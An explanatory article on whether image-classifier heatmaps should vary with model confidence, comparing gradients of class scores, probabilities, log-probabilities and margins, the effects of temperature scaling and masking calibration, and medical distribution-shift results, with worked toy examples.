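# Should explanations of image classifiers vary with model confidence, and what does explanation continuity require?

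## Class scores, confidence and heatmaps

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "cat", "washbasin" or "ladybug". Almost all current classifiers are neural networks, which pass the picture through many layers of simple arithmetic. The arithmetic depends on millions of numbers set by training on labelled pictures. A person cannot tell from these numbers why the classifier gave its answer. Explanation methods try to show why by marking the parts of a given picture that led to the answer.

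Along with the class, the classifier gives a confidence, such as 82%. Two pictures can get the same class with quite different confidence, and it isn't obvious whether their heatmaps should then differ. A user would also expect almost identical pictures to get almost identical heatmaps, but this doesn't always happen. Both issues depend on which of the classifier's several numbers the heatmap explains.

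### From pixels to a decision

A photograph reaches the classifier as a grid of numbers. A typical example is the network in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013), which takes images of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or about 150,000 numbers. Its first layer slides 96 small filters, each 7 pixels square, over this grid and records how well each spot matches each filter. Every later layer works on the output of the one before. Zeiler and Fergus found that units in layer two were activated by corners and edges, those in layer three by textures such as mesh, those in layer four by dog faces and birds' legs, and those in layer five by entire objects. The internal design of classifiers has changed a good deal since 2013, but they still take in pixels and produce one number per class.

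These numbers are the class scores, also called logits. A class score can be any number, positive or negative. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) interpret it in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* as the amount of evidence for or against the class. The *decision* is the class with the highest score, however small its lead. The *margin* is the difference between the score of one class and that of a rival. If the cat score is 5 and the dog score is 3, the margin is 2.

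People want percentages, and the softmax function makes them:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Here $z_c$ is the score of class $c$, and the sum runs over all the classes. The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the total makes the results add up to 1. If cat scores 5 and dog scores 3, $e^5$ is about 148 and $e^3$ about 20, so "cat" gets 148/168, or 88%. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) follows the usual practice of taking the largest of these probabilities as the network's *confidence*. The exponential preserves the order of the scores, so the class with the highest score also has the highest probability.

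Softmax probabilities depend only on the margins between scores. If both scores rise by 10, "cat" still gets 88%, because the factor $e^{10}$ appears in both the numerator and denominator and cancels. With just two classes and a margin of $m$, the leading class's probability is $1/(1+e^{-m})$. A class's probability can therefore rise merely because the scores of other classes fall, as Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) point out in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. Confidence also depends on the number of rival classes. A cat score of 1.5 against a single rival at 0 gives 82%. The same score against 999 rivals at 0 gives less than 0.5%, though the decision is still "cat".

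A classifier's decision doesn't show how far apart the class scores were. *Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification* (2025) gives a medical example in which a system that assigns 0.51 to "malignant" and 0.49 to "benign" reaches the same verdict as it would with 0.99 and 0.01.

*Calibration* is the agreement between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy. Of 100 predictions made at 80% confidence, 80 should be right, but the softmax formula doesn't guarantee this. Guo and colleagues found that the networks of their day were overconfident. Newer networks may not be, since *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found three of them (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT) to be underconfident on ImageNet, the standard collection of test photographs. Calibration describes groups of predictions, so even a perfectly calibrated classifier doesn't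 indicate which 20 of those 100 predictions are wrong. Confidence means the softmax number, whether or not it is calibrated. Whether bad calibration also makes a heatmap worse is a separate question.

### How a heatmap comes about

*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) defines an explanation as the collection of features that contributed to a decision for a given example. For images, the features are pixels or regions. The most common kind of explanation is an *attribution*, which gives each pixel or region a number for its contribution to the output. A heatmap shows these numbers as colours over the image. In one of the paper's examples, a network classifies a photograph as "boat", and the heatmap shows the most relevant pixels in red.

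Getting the numbers is the hard part. *Playing the network backward* (2026) compares current methods and sorts them into a handful of families, most of them at least a decade old.

Gradient methods measure how fast the class score would change if a pixel changed slightly. Simonyan and colleagues introduced the basic version for deep image classifiers. A single backward pass through the network gives this rate for every pixel in each of its three colours, and the map keeps the largest of the three, ignoring the sign. Later variants are meant to remove the speckle in such maps. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of the picture, and Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank picture to the real one. Class activation maps, such as those of Grad-CAM, are closely related but use a late layer of the network rather than the pixels, so they show blurry regions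 instead of fine detail.

Another family of methods divides the score among the pixels. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) start with the full score at the output and divide it among the units of the layer below, roughly in proportion to each unit's contribution. They repeat this layer by layer down to the pixels. The shares in each layer must add up to the original score. Montavon and colleagues compare this to current flowing through an electrical circuit. Positive pixel shares are evidence for "cat", and negative shares are evidence against it.

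Masking methods alter the image and measure how the classifier's output changes, without using its internals. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "pomeranian" and made "tennis ball" the top class. *RISE* (2018) replaces the sliding square with many random masks. It weights each mask by the classifier's confidence on the masked image and sums the weighted masks, so pixels that tend to be visible when confidence is high appear bright in the heatmap.

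The last family of methods selects a set of pixels instead of giving each pixel a score. In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, Kelly and Chockler (2025) look for a minimal sufficient set. The classifier still returns the original class when every pixel outside this set is masked, and no smaller set within it would do the same. Finding such a set exactly is intractable, so their tool, ReX, approximates it. The sets it finds cover about 4% of the image on average.

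These small sets can keep the class of the whole image while losing most of the confidence. In one of Kelly and Chockler's examples, a network classifies a whole photograph as "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.6, and the sufficient set as "washbasin" with a confidence of only 0.04. The set still qualifies because 0.04 can be the highest score among the network's 1,000 classes, and the definition requires only that the class stay the same. Kelly and Chockler noticed that explanations with much lower confidence than the original image can be poor, so they added a stricter definition under which the set must also keep a chosen fraction of the original confidence.

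Attribution methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks. For two explanations of the same prediction, the median correlation between their feature rankings was below 0.5, where 1 would mean the same order. Part of the reason may be that the methods address different questions. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, see no consensus on whether a heatmap for a husky addresses "Why husky?" or "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" Fur that separates those two breeds could be irrelevant to why the picture is a dog and not a cat. The methods also explain different model outputs. Sarpong and Commey use the class score, while Zeiler and Fergus tracked the probability.

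Two standards for judging an explanation matter most for questions about confidence and near-identical pictures. *Faithfulness* is how closely an explanation reflects what the model computes. A common test deletes the marked pixels, most important first, and measures how quickly the score falls. Looking at the map can't replace such a test, because attractive maps can fail to reflect the model's own parameters. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) credits this finding to a 2018 study by Adebayo and colleagues. *Explanation continuity* requires that nearly identical inputs get nearly identical explanations.

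### Two photographs of a cat

Suppose a classifier labels two photographs "cat", one with 82% confidence and the other with 99.8%, and a user asks for a heatmap of each. Should the difference in confidence affect the heatmaps?

The heatmaps for a confident and a less confident prediction could differ in which regions they mark. For example, the ears and whiskers might be highlighted in the confident case and something else in the doubtful one. The heatmaps could also mark the same regions, but more faintly at 82%, or differ in both pattern and strength. The distinction between pattern and strength matters because software often rescales each heatmap so that its strongest pixel gets the full colour, which removes any difference in overall strength before the user sees it.

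There is a case for not adjusting the marks for confidence. Both photographs got the same decision, and confidence may not matter to a user who wants to know why the answer was "cat" and not something else. But the 18% that went to other classes in the doubtful photograph must have a source, maybe a blurred ear or a rather dog-like snout, and someone deciding whether to rely on the answer would probably like to see it.

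This is hard to settle with real photographs. Any two differ in thousands of pixels, and Samek and colleagues note that it is generally impossible to collect true explanations to check a method against, since that would require an expert who already understood how the network decides. A toy classifier avoids these problems because anyone can see everything it does.

In a simple example, each picture consists of two patches with brightness $x_1$ and $x_2$, on an arbitrary scale where 0 is black. The classifier has two classes. The "cat" score is $2x_1 + x_2$ and the other class's score is always 0, so the margin equals the cat score. There are no hidden layers, and the softmax is the only nonlinear step. A black picture gives each class a probability of 0.5, and any brighter picture is classified as a cat.

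Image A has a brightness of 0.5 in both patches. Its cat score is 2 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5, and its confidence is $1/(1+e^{-1.5})$, or 0.818. Image B has a brightness of 2 in both patches, which gives a cat score of 2 × 2 + 2 = 6 and a confidence of $1/(1+e^{-6})$, or 0.9975.

| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness ($x_1$, $x_2$) | (0.5, 0.5) | (2, 2) |
| "Cat" score | 1.5 | 6 |
| Rival score | 0 | 0 |
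| Margin | 1.5 | 6 |
| Confidence | 0.818 | 0.9975 |
| Decision | cat | cat |

The two images represent the two photographs. B is the same picture as A with every patch four times as bright, so the balance between the patches is unchanged. The margin is also four times as large. The odds in favor of cat rise from about 4.5 to 1 for A to about 403 to 1 for B, but confidence rises by only 18 percentage points. Brightening B further would raise its margin without limit, but could add no more than a quarter of a percentage point to its confidence.

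## How the choice of score and its calibration change a heatmap

Every heatmap method explains a single number, which for a classifier can be the class score, the softmax probability, the logarithm of that probability, or the margin over a rival class. All of these lead to the same decision, but the choice among them determines whether and how confidence can affect the heatmap.

Users rarely choose on purpose between explaining the class score and explaining the probability. Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, point out that classifiers written in PyTorch, a popular programming library, usually leave out the final softmax step. Common explanation tools therefore explain the class score, even when they run a method designed for the probability. Grad-CAM was designed for class scores, but Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods,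 What is Best?*, found versions that use probabilities, so two heatmaps labelled "Grad-CAM" may explain different numbers.

### The gradient of a probability

Confidence has its clearest effect in gradient methods. Write $\nabla z_c$ for the list of rates at which the score of class $c$ changes as each pixel gets brighter, with one entry per pixel. To find the same list for the probability $p_c$, it helps to start from the logarithm of the softmax formula:

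$$\log p_c = z_c - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The gradient of the last term is an average of all the classes' score gradients, in which each class counts in proportion to its probability:

$$\nabla \log p_c = \nabla z_c - \sum_j p_j \nabla z_j$$

The gradient of a logarithm equals the gradient of the original quantity divided by that quantity. Multiplying both sides by $p_c$ therefore gives

$$\nabla p_c = p_c \Big( \nabla z_c - \sum_j p_j \nabla z_j \Big)$$

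A pixel gets a large positive number only if it raises the score of class $c$ more than it raises the average score. A pixel that raises every score equally gets zero, however large the rise.

The sum includes class $c$ itself. Moving that term out leaves only the rivals:

$$\nabla p_c = p_c(1-p_c)\Big(\nabla z_c - \sum_{s \neq c} \alpha_s \nabla z_s\Big), \qquad \alpha_s = \frac{p_s}{1-p_c}$$

Here $\alpha_s$ is rival $s$'s share of the probability not assigned to class $c$. The factor $p_c(1-p_c)$ sets the strength of the heatmap, and the bracket sets its pattern. The factor peaks at a confidence of 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as confidence nears 1, which makes the heatmap of the toy image B (99.75% confidence) about 60 times fainter than that of image A (81.8%). Apart from the score gradients themselves, the pattern depends only on how the rivals split the remaining probability.

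With two classes there is only one rival, so its share is always 1 and the pattern can't change in this way. With three classes it can. For example, suppose pictures again have two patches, and a classifier's scores are $2x_1 + x_2$ for cat, $2x_1$ for dog and $x_2$ for car. The score gradients are (2, 1) for cat, (2, 0) for dog and (0, 1) for car for every picture. Brightening patch 1 raises the cat and dog scores equally, so patch 1 helps tell a cat from a car but not from a dog. Patch 2 helps tell a cat from a dog but not from a car.

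Suppose the patches have brightness 0.90 and 0.69. Softmax then gives cat 0.6, dog 0.3 and car 0.1. The probability-weighted average of the score gradients is

0.6 × (2, 1) + 0.3 × (2, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 1) = (1.8, 0.7).

Subtracting this from cat's gradient of (2, 1) leaves (0.2, 0.3), and multiplying by 0.6 gives (0.12, 0.18). Patch 2 has the larger value, as it should when the main rival is a dog.

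Now suppose patches 1 and 2 have brightness 0.35 and 1.79 instead. Cat still gets 0.6, but dog drops to 0.1 and car rises to 0.3. The average becomes (1.4, 0.9), the difference (0.6, 0.1) and the gradient (0.36, 0.06), so patch 1 leads by six to one. Both pictures have the same decision, confidence and cat score (about 2.48), yet their heatmaps rank the patches in opposite order. A user who saw only "cat, 60%" next to each heatmap couldn't tell why, so naming the runner-up would help a lot.

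Wang and Wang call the bracket in the second formula the "weighted contrast" and prove that, as with plain gradients, it gives the pattern for Grad-CAM and several related methods when these explain the probability. In one of their examples, a network gave a photograph of a black-footed albatross a 73% probability of being a northern fulmar, a similar seabird, and only a 22% probability of being an albatross. Score-based Grad-CAM heatmaps marked much the same parts of the bird for both species. Wang and Wang then blurred the pixels that the albatross heatmap marked as counting against that class, which should have raised its probability. The probability fell to 1% when they used the score-based heatmap and rose to 84% when they used the probability-based one.

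Wang and Wang ran a similar test on five collections of look-alike birds, aircraft, dishes, flowers and cars, using only pictures whose runner-up had a probability above 10%. In the bird collection, the runner-up began with 29% of the top two classes' combined probability. When they kept only the pixels that Grad-CAM marked as favouring the runner-up and blurred the rest, its share rose to 41% with score-based heatmaps and to 78% with probability-based ones. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the bird test with their own code and got 46% and 76% respectively. They also extended the method to vision transformers, a newer kind of network. But their heatmaps had much larger negative areas than the published ones, and they had to correct an equation before they could rerun another experiment.

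These tests measure success by a probability, so they somewhat favour heatmaps that explain a probability. They're still good evidence that a score-based heatmap is a poor guide to what separates two likely classes. It may be a better guide to where the object is, since Wang and Wang found that score-based heatmaps located objects better. They recommend choosing between the two kinds of heatmap case by case.

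### The trouble with raw class scores

The gradient of a class score doesn't depend on the rival classes' scores, so the class score might suit someone who wants the marks to stay the same at any confidence. In the three-class example, the cat score has the gradient (2, 1) for every picture. But a classifier's output probabilities don't determine its individual class scores. As noted earlier, adding the same amount to every score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, observe that this amount can also vary from picture to picture. If we add any function of the pixels, $g(x)$, to every score, the differences between scores stay the same, and so do the probabilities, the decision and the training loss. But the gradient of each score changes by $\nabla g$, which can be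 anything.

In the toy classifier, adding $3x_2$ to all three scores changes their gradients to (2, 4) for cat, (2, 3) for dog and (0, 4) for car. For the cat score, patch 1 goes from twice as important as patch 2 to half as important. Yet the probabilities stay the same for every possible picture, and so do their gradients. At the picture with the dog as main rival, the gradient of the cat probability is still (0.12, 0.18), because the extra 3 appears both in the cat score's gradient and in the average subtracted from it, and cancels.

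Lerma and Lucas argue that these differences could arise without anyone deliberately adding such functions to a classifier. Because all these versions have the same training error, training does not directly favor any of them, and two runs could produce classifiers that behave identically but have very different score-based heatmaps. Their *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) also shows that a change of this kind to a real network can distort its score-based heatmaps while leaving every output and every probability-based heatmap the same.

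Class activation maps have the same weakness. Each map is a weighted sum of grids that record where each late-layer feature is present. Oh and Noh (2025) note in *Beyond Softmax* that adding the same amount to one feature's weight for all classes doesn't change the probabilities, but brightens the map wherever that feature is present. Subtracting enough turns evidence for the class into evidence against it, and because many versions of the method discard negative values, a whole region can vanish from the heatmap.

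Oh and Noh's remedy is a second output layer that makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each class. This layer is used only to make heatmaps, and the original layer still makes the decision. They tested the remedy by dimming everything in a picture that the heatmap didn't mark and measuring how far confidence fell. On photographs of cars, with a network called VGG-16, the average fall shrank from 56% to 10% for Grad-CAM but grew from 31% to 44% for the original class activation map. The results for locating objects were also mixed. A more basic drawback is that the heatmap now explains an output layer that played no part in the decision.

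If score gradients can be arbitrary, it is odd that heatmaps made from them usually look reasonable. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that ordinary training may happen to make a class score reflect how typical a picture is of its class, meaning how probable that picture would be among, for example, all pictures of cats. They tested this on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Training the network so that its scores matched this interpretation better made the heatmaps clearer and more informative, but lowered accuracy from 78.0% to 72.2%. Making the match worse made the heatmaps less clear and less informative.

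If they're right, a score-based heatmap partly shows what makes the picture look like a typical cat photograph, rather than what made the classifier prefer "cat" to "dog". That would fit Wang and Wang's finding that such heatmaps locate the object well. A deletion test that records only the fall in the class score has the same ambiguity as the heatmap it is supposed to check, so Srinivas and Fleuret recommend recording the change in probability or accuracy instead.

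### Saturation and the compromises

The main argument for class scores is *saturation*. At a confidence of 99.99%, the factor $p_c(1-p_c)$ is about 0.0001, so the probability gradient is close to zero at every pixel. The gradient is correct, since a slight change to any one pixel would have almost no effect on the probability, but it doesn't much help a user who wants to know what in the picture supports such a confident answer.

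Rescaling each heatmap to its brightest pixel hides the problem for a single picture, at least until the numbers become too small for the computer to represent accurately. It doesn't help where the strength itself matters. *GAUGE* (2026), a method for classifying examples that combine several kinds of data, some of which may be missing, uses gradients to estimate how much evidence each piece of the input carries. It takes the gradient of the class score because, with a probability-based gradient, informative pieces could appear to carry almost no evidence whenever the classifier was very sure. Lerma and Lucas, who otherwise favour probabilities, also accept that methods prone to saturation, such as Grad-CAM, may do better with scores.

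Wang and Wang's blurring tests left out every picture whose runner-up class had a probability of 10% or less, so they cover doubtful predictions, where saturation hardly occurs. The argument from saturation is about confident predictions, so both sides can be right.

One compromise is to explain the logarithm of the probability. As derived earlier, this removes the factor $p_c$ but keeps $1-p_c$, so the gradient still vanishes as confidence nears 1. It helps only when the explained class has a very low probability. Lerma and Lucas tried it with Grad-CAM and saw barely any difference from using the probability itself. This is expected, since for any single image the two gradients differ only by an overall factor, which rescaling removes. They did see a difference with RSI Grad-CAM, which combines gradients from a series of images with different probabilities.

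Another compromise is the margin. The difference $z_c - z_s$ doesn't saturate, and any function added to both scores cancels. The drawback is that it covers only one rival. In the three-class example, the margin over the runner-up has the gradient (0, 1) when the runner-up is the dog and (2, 0) when it is the car:

| Number explained | Dog is the main rival | Car is the main rival |
|---|---|---|
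| Cat score | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Cat probability | (0.12, 0.18) | (0.36, 0.06) |
| Logarithm of cat probability | (0.2, 0.3) | (0.6, 0.1) |
| Margin over the runner-up | (0, 1) | (2, 0) |

If the car narrowly overtakes the dog, the margin heatmap jumps from marking only patch 2 to marking only patch 1, whereas the probability heatmap shifts gradually. Wang and Wang also found a case where ignoring the third-placed class mattered. A network classified a photograph as a groove-billed ani, and the bird's head was evidence for that class but even stronger evidence for the shiny cowbird, which came third. The heatmap for the margin over the runner-up did not show this.

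Training experiments offer some support for using margins. *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (2026) trained networks on medical images with an added penalty meant to keep their explanations on regions that annotators had outlined. Penalties based on differences between class scores kept the explanations on these regions more precisely than penalties based on differences between probabilities, at similar accuracy. However, a quantity that works well as a training signal isn't necessarily the best one to explain after training.

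Path methods such as Integrated Gradients sum the gradients along a path from a blank picture to the real one. Even if the gradient is almost zero at the real picture, the probability must have risen somewhere along the path, and the sum includes that rise. Lerma and Lucas recommend using these methods to explain the probability, because this avoids saturation and keeps the immunity to added functions. But the user has to accept a starting picture, and the result divides up the difference between the probabilities at the two pictures rather than measuring sensitivity at the real one.

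### What temperature does to a heatmap

If a heatmap explains a probability, it matters whether that probability is well calibrated. The usual fix for bad calibration is *temperature scaling*, which divides all the class scores by one number, the temperature $T$, before the softmax. Engineers choose the $T$ that makes the probabilities best fit the true classes on labelled pictures that the network didn't train on. A temperature above 1 softens overconfident probabilities, and one below 1 sharpens underconfident ones. The decision stays the same because scaling doesn't change the order of the classes.

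Dividing the scores by a temperature can change the heatmap. For the picture with the dog as main rival, a temperature of 2 changes the probabilities from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. It also halves the score gradients, and the probability gradient becomes about (0.091, 0.079). Patch 1 now ranks above patch 2, reversing their earlier order, although the picture, the decision and everything inside the network up to the final step are the same.

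This happens because a higher temperature gives less likely rival classes more weight. In this classifier, patch 1 matters for distinguishing the cat from the car, and patch 2 for distinguishing it from the dog. Patch 1 ranks higher whenever the car has more than half the dog's probability. The car has a third of the dog's probability at the original temperature and 58% of it at a temperature of 2, with the switch at about 1.58. At a temperature of 2, a heatmap of the cat score, or of a margin, would only become half as strong, because dividing every score by the same number can't change the pattern.

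Both probability heatmaps are correct for the probabilities they explain, so choosing between them means choosing which probabilities to explain. Good calibration is a reason to prefer the fitted temperature, but not a conclusive one, because the heatmap's pattern depends on how the other classes share the remaining probability. A single temperature can make the confidence right on average while leaving those shares wrong.

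*Calibrate to Interpret* (2022), by Scafarto, Posocco and Bonnefoy, seems to be the first systematic test of whether calibration improves heatmaps. They used VGG, ResNet and EfficientNet networks on small photographs of everyday objects (CIFAR-100), dishes (Food-101) and birds. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling cut VGG's calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) from 20 to 4 percentage points. They computed heatmaps before and after calibration for 2,500 images from each dataset.

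Heatmaps from masking methods changed the most. These methods included RISE, which uses random masks, and Meaningful Perturbation, which searches for a small, smooth mask that lowers the confidence as far as possible. In preliminary trials, heatmaps from Grad-CAM and from two methods that pass the output back through the layers (LRP and DeepLIFT) changed little. This follows from the arithmetic above if those methods started from class scores, as they usually do.

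Calibration mostly improved the heatmaps. When Scafarto and colleagues deleted pixels in order of importance, confidence fell faster for the calibrated networks, even after they adjusted for the lower starting confidence. They also tried a range of temperatures with Meaningful Perturbation, and its heatmaps did best on this test at the temperature that gave the best calibration. Calibration also made this method's heatmaps more stable. When Scafarto and colleagues added slight noise to each of 150 pictures 40 times, the heatmaps varied considerably less for the calibrated network. Most other methods showed no such gain in stability.

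Scafarto and colleagues didn't tune Meaningful Perturbation's penalty settings, and part of this success may have come from calibration acting as a substitute for that tuning. The method balances the fall in confidence against penalties for large or ragged masks, and the user sets the weight of these penalties. Changing the temperature changes how much confidence counts in that balance, much as changing the penalty weights would.

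### Calibration for masked pictures

Scafarto and colleagues calibrated their networks on ordinary pictures. But a masking method mostly runs the network on pictures with grey squares, black patches or blurred areas, and the training data probably contained nothing like these. The network's confidence may therefore be poorly calibrated on masked photographs even if it is well calibrated on whole ones.

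Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, worked out what this does to an explanation. They define the value of a set of visible pixels as the amount by which seeing them reduces the network's average error, compared with a fully masked picture. The error here is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class. They prove that

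$$\text{value}(S) = \text{baseline} + I(f_S, Y) - \text{CE}(f_S)$$

The middle term, $I(f_S, Y)$, is the information that the network's output carries about the true class $Y$ when only the pixels in $S$ are visible. $\text{CE}(f_S)$ is the calibration error on those masked images. The baseline depends on how the network behaves when everything is masked, so it is the same for every set. Two equally informative regions can therefore get different values just because the network is worse calibrated with one visible than with the other.

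This result is about averages over many pictures. For a single picture, Decker and colleagues prove only an upper bound on how much miscalibration can change the heatmap. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the mean squared difference between the actual heatmap and the one that a perfectly calibrated network would give is at most twice the worst calibration error plus $\sqrt{8\log(1/\delta)}$. This bound is too loose to be useful in practice. For the Shapley values discussed below, every number in a heatmap of a probability lies between −1 and 1, so the squared difference can never exceed 4, but at 95% certainty the second term alone is about 4.9. Evidence that better calibration improves individual heatmaps therefore has to come from experiments.

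Their method, ReCalX, uses a temperature that depends on how much of the picture is masked. It works as follows:

1. Divide the range from 0% to 100% masked into equal bins, for example ten.
2. For each bin, take 200 labelled pictures and mask each one ten times at random, by an amount that falls in the bin. This gives 2,000 masked pictures.
3. Find the temperature that minimises the cross-entropy on these pictures.
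4. Whenever the explanation method queries the network on a masked picture, divide the class scores by the temperature for that amount of masking.

The top class for each masked picture stays the same, since every temperature preserves the order of the scores. Decker and colleagues tested ReCalX on four ImageNet classifiers: the older convolutional networks ResNet50 and DenseNet121, a vision transformer (ViT), and SigLIP, which matches pictures to text labels. With black patches as masks, the calibration error at the worst amount of masking was as follows, where 0 means perfect calibration:

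| Classifier | No calibration | Ordinary temperature scaling | ReCalX |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.377 | 0.264 | 0.010 |
| ViT | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 |
| SigLIP | 0.201 | 0.148 | 0.030 |

Ordinary temperature scaling, fitted on whole pictures, made the vision transformer worse, probably because the network was underconfident on whole pictures and overconfident on masked ones, so sharpening its probabilities helped with the former and hurt with the latter. The same thing happened with blurring instead of black patches. For most networks, the error tended to grow as more of the picture was masked, but ResNet50's error was largest when only a little was masked.

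Better calibration also made the heatmaps steadier. Decker and colleagues slightly changed 200 ImageNet pictures and measured how much the explanations from three masking methods moved. LIME fits a simple linear formula to the network's outputs on many masked copies, Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values (each region's average contribution over all combinations of visible regions), and feature ablation removes one region at a time. For the vision transformer with LIME and black patches, calibration reduced the average movement from 1.50 to 1.16 and the largest from 2.34 to 1.57. Movement fell for every network, method and type of mask, though in one case only from 0.777 to 0.776. Some of the instability that people blame on explanation methods therefore comes from the network's unreliable confidence on masked pictures.

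It is less certain whether the heatmaps also became more faithful. In their strictest test, Decker and colleagues removed the most important features, retrained the network and measured how much worse it performed, but they did this only on tabular data. On a set of electricity-market data, removing the top three features raised the error by 33% with ReCalX's ranking and by 24% with the original one. For images, an earlier version of the work, *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-Based Explanations* (2025), compared heatmaps with the regions that people consider important. For DenseNet and Shapley values, the correlation rose from 0.16 to 0.24. The share of positive importance inside the box around the object rose from 36% to 38%. These gains are modest, and a heatmap that agrees with people can still be unfaithful, because the network may well rely on the background.

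Temperature scaling also can't fix every kind of damage that masking does. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan that a network correctly classified as "tumor". Masking irrelevant parts of the scan flipped the answer to "healthy", even though the tumour was still visible. Masking pushed the network's answers towards "healthy" in general. Changing the temperature can't flip such an answer back, because it doesn't change the order of the classes.

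Their own correction, MCal, replaces the vector of class scores $z$ with $Wz + b$. They fit $W$ and $b$ so that the answers on masked pictures agree with the network's answers on whole ones. Fitting a separate correction for each amount of masking worked better than using one for all, much as in ReCalX. On medical images, text and tables, MCal reduced the skew more than temperature scaling did, without lowering accuracy. But the number of parameters grows with the square of the number of classes. A scan classifier with two classes needs six, while an ImageNet classifier with 1,000 would need about a million, and Sridhar and colleagues warn that fitting so many can easily go wrong.

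ReCalX and MCal make the heatmap show more accurately what each region reveals about the true class, but the heatmap then describes the network plus a correction that the network doesn't use when it classifies a picture for the user. Someone looking for faults in the network itself might prefer the uncorrected heatmap.

### When the pictures come from another hospital

All of these corrections assume that the labelled pictures used for calibration resemble those the classifier will later be used on. Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, examined what happens when they don't. They trained ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 networks to detect collapsed lungs and fluid around the lungs. They used CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays, both to train the networks and to fit the temperatures, then tested the networks on MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a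 different hospital system.

The fitted temperatures lay between 0.75 and 0.82. The networks were thus underconfident on CheXpert, and calibration sharpened their probabilities. On the other hospital's X-rays, this made the networks more confident in their mistakes:

| Network and condition | Confidence when wrong, before | Confidence when wrong, after |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, collapsed lung | 0.833 | 0.864 |
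| ResNet-50, fluid | 0.721 | 0.764 |
| DenseNet-121, collapsed lung | 0.791 | 0.819 |
| DenseNet-121, fluid | 0.702 | 0.741 |

The overall calibration error hardly moved, so anyone who checked only that figure would have missed the change.

For a yes-or-no answer, a temperature below 1 raises the confidence of every prediction, right or wrong, so all four numbers were certain to rise once Zhang and colleagues had fitted temperatures below 1. It is more informative that the temperatures fitted to the original hospital's data sharpened the predictions, and that this sharpening brought no benefit on the new hospital's data. The study has only one pair of datasets and fitted the temperatures on just 202 X-rays, but it is a realistic case in which a standard calibration method makes wrong answers look more trustworthy.

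For a single yes-or-no output, changing the temperature alters the strength of a gradient heatmap but not its pattern. Zhang and colleagues made Grad-CAM heatmaps for DenseNet's most confident findings of a collapsed lung. The heatmaps for 15 of the 18 correct findings centred on the upper right lung, and those for the eight wrong findings had the same pattern, so the heatmaps would not have revealed the mistakes.

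## Explaining a decision and explaining its sensitivity

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "car" and a heatmap marks the headlights. The heatmap could mean that the headlights contributed a lot to the car score, or that a slight change to them would change the score a lot. Montavon and colleagues distinguish between asking "what makes this image a car?" and "what makes this image more/less a car?" The answers can differ, because the headlights may contribute a lot to the score even if making them slightly brighter would barely change it.

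Explanations of a decision and explanations of its sensitivity can respond to confidence in opposite ways. A confident prediction usually has more evidence behind it, but a slight change to the image has less effect on its probability.

### Sensitivity

The gradient methods described earlier give sensitivity explanations. A common version squares the gradient:

$$R_i = \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2, \qquad \sum_i R_i = \|\nabla f\|^2$$

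Here $f$ is the output that the heatmap explains, and $x_i$ is the brightness of pixel $i$. The pixel scores add up to the squared length of the gradient, so they show how much each pixel contributes to the steepness of the output, not to its value. In *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*, Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016) applied the same formula to text and noted that this total isn't directly related to the amount of evidence for a class.

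The toy classifier shows why. Its cat score is $2x_1 + x_2$, so the gradient is (2, 1) and its squared components are 4 and 1. They add up to 5 for image A, image B and even a black picture, which contains no evidence of a cat. Squaring also removes the sign and turns a two-to-one ratio between the patches into four to one.

Researchers were using sensitivity analysis on neural networks in the 1990s. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) turned it into a general way to explain single predictions. For two classes, the explanation is the gradient of the probability of the positive class. The sign of each entry shows whether increasing that feature would raise or lower the probability, and the size shows how strongly.

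In one of their examples, a classifier separates the flower *Iris versicolor* from two other species of iris. The explanations for the other two differ. *Setosa* is not *versicolor* because its petals are smaller, and *virginica* is not *versicolor* because its petals are larger. A ranking of features for the whole collection would have shown only that petal size matters. Baehrens and colleagues also applied the method to drug discovery. Chemists modifying a promising compound need to know the prediction's sensitivity because they want to find which change would make the compound less likely to be toxic.

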